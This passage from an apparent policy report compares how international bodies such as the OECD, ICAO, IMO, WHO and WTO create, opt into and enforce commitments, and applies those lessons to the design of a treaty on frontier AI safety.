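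The right to abstain has thus not made binding rules popular, even though it lets a member avoid a Decision it dislikes without legal penalty. Members that do not abstain must still accept a legal duty and in some cases take it through parliament. A Recommendation requires neither and may achieve much of the same effect. The OECD reports a high level of implementation for its standards, which it attributes to the evidence behind them, adoption by consensus, and periodic reviews. If this self-assessment is even roughly correct, governments have little reason to take on the extra burden of a Decision unless they need a guarantee from one another.

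### The Mutual Acceptance of Data

Governments did need such a guarantee for chemical safety testing. Before a company can sell a new pesticide or industrial chemical, regulators commonly require studies of how toxic it is, how it breaks down and how it affects wildlife. In the 1970s many countries were introducing or tightening these requirements. A company that wanted to sell in several of them might have to repeat much the same studies for each regulator, which would take a lot of money and laboratory animals.

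In May 1981 the Council adopted a Decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data in the Assessment of Chemicals. Each member must accept safety data from a test carried out in another member country if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The Guidelines describe how to perform particular tests, and the Principles govern how a laboratory plans, records, reports and archives a study. If five countries would each have required a company to run its own €1 million set of tests, the Decision saves the company €4 million.

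The duty requires regulators only to accept the data. They may still draw their own conclusions, so one country can ban a chemical that another permits, even when both rely on the same study.

In the 1970s American investigators found fabricated and careless safety studies, most notoriously at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large contract testing firm. This gave regulators good reason to worry about relying on distant laboratories, so in 1989 the Council adopted a Decision-Recommendation on compliance with the laboratory principles. It requires each country to run a monitoring programme in which government inspectors visit laboratories and audit individual studies. Countries must also have a way to answer one another's questions when there is good reason to doubt a particular laboratory.

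Teams from other participating countries then evaluate each national programme, including its inspectors' methods, so a Canadian regulator can rely on Japanese inspectors instead of inspecting a laboratory in Japan itself. The arrangement was probably easier to accept because foreign inspectors do not inspect private laboratories directly.

A 1997 Decision opened the system to countries outside the OECD. A newcomer starts as a provisional adherent and must accept data from existing participants while it builds its own inspection programme. Those participants do not have to accept its data until the programme passes an evaluation. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have become full participants, some only for certain classes of chemical. The system is fully opt-in for non-members because nothing binds them until they apply. This precedent is relevant to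 AI because China is not an OECD member.

In *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), the OECD estimated that its work on chemicals saves governments and industry about €309 million a year, largely by avoiding repeated tests. That is roughly double its 2010 estimate. The OECD runs the system it was evaluating, and its figure depends on how many tests regulators would otherwise have required a second time, which nobody can observe. But the figure is net of the programme's costs, so the savings would still exceed those costs even if the estimate contained a fairly large error.

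### The Codes of Liberalisation and the national contact points

The Codes of Liberalisation are twenty years older. In the Convention, members agree to "maintain and extend the liberalisation of capital movements", and in December 1961 the Council turned this aim into two binding Decisions. One covers capital movements, such as direct investment and cross-border loans. The other covers "current invisible operations", mainly cross-border services such as insurance and transport.

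Members commit to removing their restrictions on a list of operations and to not discriminating among one another. Each may lodge reservations for operations it is not ready to open, and may temporarily suspend its commitments in a serious economic crisis. For part of the list, a member cannot restore a reservation it has withdrawn, so commitments tend to grow over time. Members examine one another's remaining restrictions and press for their removal. No court hears disputes under the Codes, and a member that breaks them faces no formal sanction.

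Reservations let governments accept only part of a Code. A government that wants to restrict foreign purchases of land can exclude that one operation without abstaining from the whole Code on capital movements. The Codes' effects are harder to establish than the 1981 Decision's savings on chemical tests. OECD members opened their capital markets, but so did many other countries in the 1980s and 1990s, often for reasons that had little to do with the OECD.

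A third Decision, the OECD's *Decision of the Council on the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* (2000, revised in June 2023), binds governments to support guidelines that do not bind companies. Each adhering government must maintain a national contact point, an office that handles complaints, such as the Canadian one in the China Gold case. The government must staff and fund the office and submit it to periodic peer review. The offices must also meet regularly and report to the OECD's Investment Committee.

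When a trade union or campaign group complains about a company, the contact point first assesses whether the matter deserves further examination. If it does, the contact point offers to help the parties reach a settlement, for example through mediation if both agree. At the end it publishes a statement, even if the company refused to take part. It may also say whether it thinks the company observed the guidelines, but only if domestic law and its own procedures allow this.

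Even the binding duties leave governments wide discretion. Governments must fund their contact points adequately, but "taking into account internal budget capacity and practices", and a contact point may be anything from one senior official to a panel of independent experts. The Investment Committee can clarify the guidelines but may not reach conclusions about individual companies.

By 2025 the network covered 52 countries, according to eri.kz's *OECD Annual Report on National Contact Point Activity in 2025* (2026), so at least fourteen were outside the OECD. This is good evidence that governments will accept a duty to create a modest institution, but much weaker evidence about how companies behave, which depends on what the offices do with the complaints.

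### Why governments accepted these duties

Mutual acceptance gives each country something it can get only from the others. If one member had abstained in 1981, foreign regulators could have refused data from its laboratories, which would probably have lost business to competitors in participating countries. The abstainer could have ended this disadvantage at any time by joining. The agreement would otherwise have done it little harm, so it would have had no strong reason to block the others. A frontier state whose companies would lose foreign sales under a safety standard is in a different position, because joining would add to its burden instead of removing it.

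Several of the minor Decisions follow the same logic. An exporter of tractors or seeds wants a test report or certificate that foreign buyers and officials will recognise, and its government obtains this by joining the common scheme. The OECD's membership also helped. Posner and Sykes argue that like-minded states fear each other's decisions less, and this applies fairly well to a group of mostly wealthy democracies with large chemical industries.

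Chemical tests also suited a common rule for technical reasons. Two competent laboratories that follow the same method should get similar results, and an inspector can check archived records to see whether a laboratory did the work it reported. The methods are stable enough that a guideline can remain useful for years, although the OECD revises its guidelines. A Decision on model evaluations would need comparably reliable test methods.

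A subject's sensitivity seems to have affected how members wrote a Decision more than whether they adopted one. On chemicals, they let each government make the most contentious choice, whether to permit a substance. On capital movements, where governments wanted to keep control in a crisis, they added reservations and a right to suspend commitments. On corporate conduct, they put the legal duties on governments and made only recommendations to companies. Three cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that a Decision on a sensitive subject is likely to give members ways out of its obligations in addition to the right to abstain.

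It is hard to establish how often members have abstained. The OECD's list of the fifteen instruments from 2024 and 2025 names no abstainers. A low number would also be hard to interpret, because a committee might drop or weaken a draft before any member needs to abstain.

The best-known abstentions concern a Recommendation. In 1998 Luxembourg and Switzerland, which both had large financial industries and strict bank secrecy, abstained when the Council approved a report and Recommendation on harmful tax competition. The other members went ahead, as article 6 allows, but without two of the countries whose practices they most wanted to change. The two countries accepted the OECD's standard on exchanging tax information only in March 2009, when the largest economies were threatening to blacklist uncooperative financial centres.

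## Opting in, opting out and the power to block the willing

International organisations differ in whether a government that stays silent can take on an obligation, as it can at the OECD. They also differ in whether a government that does not want to join an agreement can stop the others from making it, even though the agreement would never bind that government.

### What happens to a state that does nothing

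A treaty that needs ratification does not bind a state that does nothing, and its supporters have to wait for enough governments to ratify it before it takes effect. The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, took 28 months to enter into force. The current version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, took five and a half years, from November 1974 to May 1980, according to the legal database i-law.

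A different default can increase the number of adopters without changing anyone's mind. Suppose twenty governments in a forty-member body want a standard, five oppose it and fifteen have no firm view. If each government must ratify the standard, it may bind only the twenty. If it binds every member that doesn't reject it by a deadline, it binds thirty-five, and the five opponents still stay out.

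Civil aviation has used such a default since the 1940s. Article 37 of the Chicago Convention lets the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) set standards on matters such as airworthiness, pilot licences and air traffic control. Under article 90, ICAO's Council adopts them by a two-thirds vote, so 24 of its 36 member governments can adopt a standard for all 193 parties to the convention. The standard takes effect three months after the Council sends it out, or later if the Council prefers, unless a majority of the parties register disapproval.

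Article 38 then allows each state to depart from the standard. A government that finds compliance impracticable, or considers a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO of the difference immediately, or within sixty days if the standard has been amended. ICAO passes the notice on to the other parties, but nobody has to approve the government's reasons. A state can therefore opt out of a single paragraph and keep the rest.

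Opting out of an aviation standard may still limit where a country's aircraft can fly. Under article 33, states must recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences only if the requirements behind them meet the international minimum, so other states may turn away aircraft from a country with laxer rules. Some governments neither follow a standard nor give the required notice that their rules differ, so the absence of a notice is weak evidence of compliance.

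Shipping moved to a similar default after the older procedure failed. Amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS needed express acceptance from two-thirds of the parties, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, acknowledges that such requirements caused long delays. None of the amendments that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances.

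The 1974 version introduced "tacit acceptance" for most of the technical rules. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting in an expanded Maritime Safety Committee adopt an amendment and set a date for its acceptance, normally two years later and at least one. The amendment fails if, by that date, more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months after that date for every party that has not objected.

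This procedure is faster but can still take years. According to i-law's list, amendments of May 2018 entered into force after about 20 months, those of June 2015 after 25 and those of May 2016 after 43. The longest wait was partly deliberate, because the IMO groups many changes together so that shipbuilders do not face new rules every year. The IMO still uses express acceptance for amendments to its own founding treaty. It adopted a set of such amendments in December 2021, and i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* lists them as not yet in force.

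Governments must act if they want to stay out of the World Health Organization (WHO)'s International Health Regulations, which have 196 parties and cover matters such as reporting disease outbreaks. The WHO's assembly adopted a set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. Its Director-General notified the parties on 19 September, giving them ten months to reject the amendments or enter reservations. The British government told Parliament that officials had until 19 July 2025 to complete their domestic review. The amendments entered into force for most of the WHO's members on 19 September 2025.

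The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. Israel and Italy also announced rejections. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a statement from the US health department (HHS), claimed that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel bans. This claim was wrong. The South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, points out that the amendments give the WHO no new powers, and the regulations define its emergency recommendations as non-binding advice. But the statement was right that silence would have bound the United States, even though it was already leaving the WHO.

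Opting out can also leave states following different procedures. Amendments adopted in 2022 shortened the period for rejecting later amendments from eighteen months to ten. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the shorter period, so they kept the eighteen-month one and had until March 2026 to decide on the 2024 amendments.

| Procedure | A state that does nothing | What defeats the text for everyone | Time to take effect |
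|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty ratification | Has no obligations | Too few ratifications | No limit: 28 months for the Chicago Convention, 67 for SOLAS |
| Aviation standards | Must comply | Less than two-thirds support on the Council, or disapproval by a majority of parties | At least three months after the Council sends the standard out |
| Technical amendments to SOLAS | Must comply | Less than two-thirds support in committee, or objections from over a third of parties or half of world tonnage | 20 to 43 months after adoption in the three examples |
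| Amendments to the health regulations | Must comply | Failure to pass in the WHO's assembly | 12 months after notification |

In all three opt-out systems, the default mostly affects governments that are undecided or inattentive. The United States and China have enough officials to read every notice about AI and reject what they dislike. An opt-out rule for frontier models would thus be more effective at bringing in countries without frontier developers than countries with them. It would also force a reluctant frontier state to reject the standard publicly and explain why. That might embarrass some governments, but the American reaction to the health amendments suggests that others would be proud to do it.

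### One objector and 131 supporters

A World Trade Organization (WTO) member that does nothing stays outside a plurilateral agreement, which is an agreement among only some of the organization's 166 members. Under Article II of the WTO's founding agreement, the plurilateral agreements listed in Annex 4 bind the members that accept them and create neither obligations nor rights for the rest.

Adding an agreement to that list is much harder than accepting one. Under article X:9, the members' ministers may add one "exclusively by consensus", so a country that will never join an agreement can still keep it off the list. No agreement has yet entered Annex 4 this way. The agreements on the original list came from the negotiations that created the WTO in 1995.

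A place in Annex 4 gives the parties access to the WTO's dispute system and staff. It can also allow them to depart from the most-favoured-nation principle, which obliges WTO members to extend trade advantages they grant one country to all the others. According to the Hinrich Foundation's *What is behind the e-commerce standoff at the WTO*, a group that wants to depart from this principle in trade in goods or services needs the consent of the whole membership, which it can obtain by adding its agreement to the rulebook.

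The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement does not depend on such a departure. Jose's *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement* describes its main duties, which are to publish the rules on foreign investment, simplify applications and cooperate with other governments and investors. The agreement does not open markets to foreign investors, protect their property or let them sue governments. Poorer countries can delay some duties until they receive technical help. Seventy members began the work in December 2017 and finished the text in November 2023.

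They then spent more than two years trying to add it to Annex 4. *Are We One Step Away from a Ministerial Decision* (Comont, 2026) reports that they could not even get it onto the agenda of the February 2024 ministerial conference. Jose counts about a dozen formal requests. India, South Africa and Turkey blocked them. South Africa dropped its objection in December 2025, and Turkey later did the same.

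That left India as the only objector when ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. Kanth (2026), in *India blocks IFDA at MC14*, reports that the Cameroonian hosts and Mozambique, speaking for the African members, pleaded with India to let the agreement through. India refused on 28 March. By June the agreement had 131 supporters, 94 of them developing countries.

The United States has not joined the IFDA but did not object to adding it to the WTO rulebook, according to WTTL's *India still rejects IFDA as WTO rule*. If every uninterested member did the same, members could stay out of an agreement without blocking those who want it, but article X:9 does not require them to do so.

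### India's reasons and the supporters' replies

*India challenges move to incorporate IFDA into WTO framework* (Kanth, 2025) summarises the legal case that India set out in a December 2025 paper. In 2004 the WTO's General Council, which takes decisions between ministerial conferences, dropped investment from the negotiating agenda. India argues that no later decision has reversed this, that new subjects need ministers' approval before negotiations begin, and that an agreement on investment is not a "trade agreement" in the sense of article X:9.

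According to Jose, the supporters reply that members have negotiated plurilateral agreements without such approval before, and that the WTO's competence already extends beyond trade in the narrow sense. Neither side has a decisive argument about the mandate, but India does not need one because Article X:9 lets a member withhold its consent without a good reason, or any reason.

India's political argument is stronger. In a negotiation that covers many subjects, a country can offer a concession on investment in return for one on farming. If a group settles investment separately, the country can no longer make that exchange. India also fears that wealthy members will pursue the subjects they care about while those that matter to poor countries wait, and that small delegations cannot follow so many parallel talks. Several small delegations did complain about the number of meetings on WTO reform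 in October 2026, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026).

Supporters answer that the general negotiations have been deadlocked for years, so there is little to divert attention from. They also note that many developing countries are in the agreement and that its benefits extend to members that stay outside. These are good arguments for this particular agreement, but they do not fully answer India's worry about bargaining chips, because a country can like one plurilateral agreement and still lose influence if such agreements become common. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) finds it inconsistent that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group has nothing good to say about plurilateral agreements when two-thirds of its members are in this one. The group's position is easier to understand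 if its members like this agreement but object to the precedent it sets.

*Investment facilitation for development at WTO*, a paper from an Indian research institute, objects that the agreement turns domestic administrative practices into international obligations. But those obligations would bind only governments that accept the agreement. Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal, in SMN News' *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, add that India has already carried out many of the same reforms at home. Mehta, in *India's WTO Paradox*, finds a similar contradiction between India's opposition at the WTO and its enthusiasm for bilateral trade agreements and small coalitions elsewhere.

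India may have had other motives. The Lowy Institute's *What is India's game at the WTO?* (2026) attributes the block mainly to rivalry with China, which led the campaign for the agreement, and suggests that India wants leverage in other disputes. One of these may be the dispute over its programme of buying and storing food grain, which several developed countries say distorts trade. If India does want leverage, a state choosing between abstaining and blocking may consider more than the harm the text would do and the resentment a block would cause. It may block even a harmless text in the hope of winning a concession for lifting the veto.

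India has since become less categorical. In September 2026 the BRICS group of emerging economies, which India chaired, issued a summit declaration recognising the importance of finding "appropriate pathways" for bringing plurilateral agreements into WTO law. Days later India proposed principles for safeguards, including one that staying out of an agreement should not prejudice a member's rights. The Indian Express' *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal* (2026) calls this a softening. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree over whether the change is serious. India's proposal leaves the actual safeguards for later negotiation.

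### Sixty-six members go ahead without the others

The Agreement on Electronic Commerce covers matters such as electronic signatures, contracts and customs forms. Its participants also failed to get it added to Annex 4, despite asking the General Council in February and December 2025. On 28 March 2026, the day India blocked the investment agreement, 66 members decided instead to apply the e-commerce agreement among themselves. They account for about 70 per cent of world trade, according to DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a joint press release from the Australian, Japanese and Singaporean governments.

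The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) contains the text of the agreement, which enters into force thirty days after the 45th acceptance. The European Union's acceptance counts as 27, so the EU and eighteen others are enough. Participants are preparing to bring the agreement into force by mid-2027 (eTrade for all, *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*). Meeting that date would also weaken one of India's legal arguments, which relies on reading article X:9 as allowing only the parties to a treaty already in force to request its addition to Annex 4.

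The participants cannot use the WTO's dispute system for this agreement, so they copied its rules into an interim annex, with a committee of the parties replacing the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body. The committee adopts a ruling unless it decides by consensus not to, so the losing party cannot block the ruling if the winner objects. At the WTO, by contrast, the consensus rule let a minority keep the agreement out of the rulebook.

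The copied system is probably weaker than the original. When a WTO member wins a dispute and the loser does not comply, the winner can, in some circumstances, retaliate under a different WTO agreement, for example by raising tariffs on goods. The interim annex replaces references to all the WTO agreements with references to the e-commerce agreement alone. A winner could therefore apparently suspend only e-commerce benefits and would still have to keep its tariff commitments.

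The participants also kept a veto, because the committee must agree by consensus to propose an amendment. Once two-thirds of the parties accept a change to their obligations, it binds only those that have accepted it. A party can withdraw on just sixty days' notice.

China is among the 66, but the United States is not. *JSI plurilateral on e-commerce concludes without US participation* (Kanth, 2026) notes that the first Trump administration pressed for the negotiations in 2017. Before the March conference, the US trade representative spoke favourably of "interim plurilaterals" among willing members. Third World Resurgence, a magazine critical of the agreement, argues that WTO law contains no such category.

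Since then, the dispute has been about the use of the organisation's name, head and staff. The agreement names the WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, as its depositary, the person who holds the official text and records acceptances. Under the agreement, the WTO Secretariat is also expected to service it. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a long debate about this in July 2026. Pakistan said it had no problem with the substance, but objected that nobody had consulted the other members about using WTO institutions. India asked what the institutional basis for the arrangements was. Okonjo-Iweala argued that certifying the agreement complied with international law and that WTO rules did not prevent it.

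In October the United States argued that the WTO's director-general had no authority to act as depositary while members were blocking the agreement's addition to the rulebook. The European Union disagreed. The critics cannot prevent 45 acceptances, but they may be able to deny the participants use of the WTO's staff and budget. The participants could then appoint another depositary and pay for their own secretariat, which would be inconvenient but should not end the agreement.

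Another arrangement lapsed at the same conference in Yaoundé when WTO members did not renew it. Under the arrangement, which dated from 1998 and needed periodic renewal, they had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded software. Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses* reports that nineteen members then agreed to keep such trade duty-free among themselves. If a commitment has an expiry date and renewal requires consensus, one objector can end it by declining to extend it.

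### An appeal system for those who want one

The WTO also has an opt-in scheme that never needed the consent of the whole membership. In an ordinary WTO dispute, a panel rules and the losing side can appeal to a standing Appellate Body. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for years, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear new cases. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal "into the void" and leave the case unresolved indefinitely.

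In April 2020 a group of WTO members created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). wtoplurilaterals.info's *The MPIA* counts 47 members at the start. They promised to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators and to accept the result. Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules already allowed arbitration when the parties agreed to it. The participants only had to agree in advance and notify the other WTO members, so there was no decision for the United States to veto.

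Outsiders also cannot block appointments, because the ten arbitrators come from a pool that the participants choose by consensus among themselves. *MPIA Update* (2025) describes how the participants renewed half of the pool in June 2025.

Membership has grown slowly but steadily. In October 2025 the arrangement covered 58 WTO members and 59.5 per cent of world trade, according to MLex's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025). Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova joined in early 2026, according to the participants in the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026). Members include China, Japan and the European Union, but not the United States or India, which can still block panel rulings by appealing to the non-functioning Appellate Body.

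The arrangement has produced two binding awards in more than five years. Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, examines the arrangement's procedures after the first award, in a case the European Union brought against Colombia over frozen chips. The second, in July 2025, went largely against China in a dispute with the European Union over Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad. Two awards are little evidence about compliance. But China had accepted binding appeals in advance, even though the United States had not, in a system where it expects to win some cases as well as lose them.

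### Choosing a legal home for an AI agreement

The WTO rulebook would be a poor place for a safety standard on frontier models, because any of the 166 members could block it, including one with no AI industry that wanted a concession on something else. A standard outside the rulebook could still raise problems under WTO law if its adopters restricted imports of AI services. If they barred every model from a country that had not accepted the standard, that country could complain of discrimination. The adopters would have a better defence if they applied the same test to every model, wherever its developer was based. WTO law also has exceptions for protecting life and national security, but a government might have to justify using them.

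A separate treaty, modelled on the e-commerce agreement, would avoid the veto. Its founders should decide at the start who will hold the text, employ the staff and pay for both. A national government could hold the text instead of an international organisation, as the United States does for the Chicago Convention. The founders would also need their own penalties, because outside the WTO they could not simply rely on the threat of higher tariffs.

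Founders who want to use an existing organisation's staff and expertise should look for a provision that already lets some members act together, as article 25 did for the appeal arrangement. The OECD's abstention rule is one such provision, although China is not an OECD member. An agreement to recognise one another's model evaluations might not require amending any organisation's rules, but a power to halt training would almost certainly require a new treaty.

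An opt-out procedure is most useful for revising a treaty's technical annexes after states have ratified the treaty. Even then, the examples from shipping and health are slow compared with AI development. The forty-three months in the shipping example is longer than the time between the releases of GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the twelve months in the health example is longer than the average gap between American and Chinese models. Aviation's three-month minimum is more promising, but states accept it partly because they can easily depart from a standard.

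The negotiators would also have to decide whose objections should count most. SOLAS counts merchant tonnage so that a few large shipping nations can together stop an amendment. An AI treaty could similarly count computing power, but the United States may well have more than half of the world's total. If so, a fifty per cent threshold would let it defeat any update by itself.

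## What makes a commitment enforceable

When a state ratifies a treaty, it takes on a legal duty, but no international police force will make it comply. Other states have to notice a breach and respond. An AI agreement would bind governments rather than developers, so a government could pass the law that the agreement requires and never enforce it.

Enforcement reduces the expected benefit of breaking a commitment. Let *g* be the gain from a breach, *d* the probability that others detect it and *c* the penalty they then impose. The breach is worthwhile if *g* > *d* × *c*. If skipping a safety test is worth €10 million to a company and it has an even chance of escaping detection, the penalty must exceed €20 million to deter it. The formula leaves out habit, conscience and domestic politics, which often lead governments to keep their commitments even when they would gain from a breach. But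 it separates detecting breaches from penalising them, which require different tools.

### The main tools

Most day-to-day enforcement happens through national law. A treaty can require each party to make an act a crime, or to make good conduct a condition of a licence. The party's police, courts and regulators then deal with offenders, using powers that no international body has, such as the power to search offices. Both *d* and *c* depend on those institutions, so the same treaty can lead to strict enforcement in one country and none in another.

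Reporting and peer review help to expose such differences. A government describes what it has done, officials from other countries question it, and the group publishes its findings. The OECD's system for chemical test data relies on such reviews. They are inexpensive, but reviewers may be lenient because their own countries will also be reviewed.

Inspection suits cases in which a state's own word is not enough. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, measure nuclear material and compare the results with the state's accounts. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that this degree of outside control was unprecedented and says states accepted it because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk.

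Dispute settlement lets a state harmed by a breach bring a claim. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains why this suits some subjects better than others. In trade agreements, states exchange concessions, so a broken promise has an obvious victim with a reason to complain. Other governments lose little when a government mistreats its own citizens, so human rights treaties rely on reports, monitoring and individual complaints. In disarmament, all states have an interest in each state's compliance, so independent inspection is important. Preventing unsafe AI development is probably closest to disarmament, since a model that helps someone build a weapon could harm people in any country.

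States can also raise *c* by withholding something valuable, such as funds, voting rights, recognition of certificates or trade. These penalties usually also hurt the states that impose them. A retaliatory tariff, for instance, raises prices at home, so governments may hesitate to use it. Publicity does much less harm to the states that use it, but embarrassment alone will not move a government that does not mind it. Publicity works better when voters, investors or banks act on the information.

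States that break a treaty may face consequences even if it has no punishment clause. Koremenos (2014) contrasts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no such clause, with the International Coffee Agreements of the 1960s and later, which set out punishments in great detail. Koremenos argues that states sometimes deliberately leave punishment out of the text and handle it informally.

### The Anti-Bribery Convention

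In 1977 the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. Foreign competitors could still pay bribes, and some could deduct them from their taxes. American companies complained, and the US government spent years pressing other exporting countries to adopt the same rule. Governments signed the resulting OECD Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997, and it entered into force in 1999. Its parties must make foreign bribery a crime, punish it effectively and help one another's investigators.

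Each party is tempted to go easy on its own exporters, so Article 5 forbids prosecutors to consider national economic interest, relations with another state or the identity of the suspect. A Working Group of all the parties checks compliance through compulsory evaluations, in which officials from other countries examine a party's laws and cases. No country can veto the findings about itself, and the group publishes every report, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). Other matters, such as whether to admit a new country, still require consensus (OECD, *Working Group on Bribery*).

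According to the OECD's *The Fight Against Foreign Bribery*, if a government ignores the recommendations of the OECD Working Group on Bribery, the group can send a high-level mission, issue a public statement or warn businesses to take extra care with companies from that country. It cannot impose fines or trade restrictions.

This pressure has sometimes helped. In 2006 Britain stopped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia, citing national security. The Working Group criticised Britain sharply, and in 2010 Parliament passed a much stricter Bribery Act. The group's criticism was not the only cause, since the decision had also caused an outcry at home. The pressure has worked less well in Spain, which received 70 recommendations from the group in 2022. By the follow-up report, Spain had fully implemented 15, partly implemented 21, and done nothing about the other 34,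 according to the National Law Review's *Spain’s Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025).

By the end of 2024, criminal proceedings in the 46 parties had led to sanctions against at least 752 people and 315 companies for foreign bribery. Administrative and civil proceedings added 201 sanctions. But sixteen parties had never reported a sanction of any kind. New criminal sanctions against individuals have also slowed, from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year from 2022 to 2024.

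These figures cover only punishments for bribery. A country with few exporters may have had little to prosecute, and nobody knows how many bribes companies paid or how many the law deterred. It is still hard to believe that more than a third of the parties had no case worth bringing in up to 25 years.

For most of the convention's history, the United States was its most active enforcer. In February 2025 President Trump paused most FCPA enforcement for 180 days and ordered new guidelines that would put American interests and competitiveness first. The Justice Department issued them in June, which effectively ended the pause. They direct prosecutors towards cases that involve drug cartels, harm to American companies, national security or serious misconduct. Some of these priorities are difficult to reconcile with article 5.

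In enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the Justice Department reached agreements with two companies and indicted a third in the second half of 2025, according to the winter edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which handles civil cases, brought no new ones that year. By July 2026, the Justice Department's website listed only one corporate enforcement action for the year, according to McBride's *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*. Scoular, an American company, agreed to pay more than $10 million over bribes to Mexican officials, and the department emphasised that some of the money had reached people linked to a cartel. The department has also tried to drop some prominent older prosecutions, according to the summer edition of Mondaq's report.

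Carothers concludes in *The Startling Reversal of U.S. Global Anti-Corruption Policy* (2026) that the U.S. administration is erasing earlier gains, though some sources of resilience remain. Prosecutors still pursue individuals, and in October 2026 a former sales manager at an aircraft maintenance company pleaded guilty, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). Other governments are also still acting against corruption. Australia and Brazil resolved long-running cases that month, and Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand applied to join the convention in 2025. Ukraine has completed its accession, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Сибіга*.

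The United States reduced enforcement through a presidential order to its own prosecutors, without leaving the convention or repealing its law. The other parties can criticise this in the next evaluation, but they have no penalty that would change the US government's decision.

### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaties had a stronger means of enforcement. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985, which committed them to research and cooperation but required no cuts in CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 added binding limits on production and consumption.

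A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have kept using cheap CFCs and even attracted factories from countries with limits. To prevent this, Article 4 required parties to stop importing the controlled substances from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force in January 1989. Export bans followed, along with limits on products that contained the substances, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Non-parties that could show they met the protocol's limits could be exempted, which made the restrictions easier to defend as environmental policy rather than protectionism.

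Suppose a country outside the protocol makes refrigerators and sells half of them to parties. It saves a little on each refrigerator by using CFCs but loses half its sales. As more of its customers join, the loss grows, so each new party gives the remaining outsiders another reason to join. To avoid starting too small, the protocol could not enter into force until at least eleven states accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it.

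The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations, and they have eliminated almost 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the protocol's restrictions on trade with non-parties. South Korea, a large exporter of electrical goods, had good reason to fear them and joined in 1992. But companies such as DuPont were developing substitutes, which made the limits much cheaper to meet. Developing countries also received a ten-year delay and a fund to help pay for the change. Donors set the fund at $160 million for its first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined, which they did in 1991 and 1992 respectively.

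The parties to the Montreal Protocol have treated members that break its limits more gently than countries outside the treaty. A committee of ten parties examines each case and can recommend help, a warning or suspension of treaty privileges. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production, the parties restricted its CFC exports and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000.

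Outsiders could detect breaches by sampling the air, without entering a factory, so compliance did not depend on honest reporting alone. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although no country had declared new production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

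### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows that a body can impose serious consequences without creating a legal duty. The leaders of seven large economies founded it in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has 40 members and works with regional bodies that extend its standards to about 200 countries and territories. Its forty Recommendations, adopted by consensus, are soft law. They include requirements that banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

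Assessors from other countries check a country's laws against the Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and judge separately whether the system works in practice. If they find serious weaknesses, the country normally has a year to correct them. If it makes too little progress, the FATF can agree an action plan with its government and put the country on a public "grey list". A separate blacklist contains the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran.

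For blacklisted countries, the FATF tells governments to make their banks carry out extra checks and sometimes to go further. It does not ask for automatic extra checks on grey-listed countries, but many banks make them anyway. A bank in New York or Frankfurt that handles a suspicious payment risks a large fine and may earn little from customers in a small country, so it may delay payments or close accounts. The European Union also bases its list of high-risk countries largely on the FATF's, and the EU list has legal consequences for banks in the EU.

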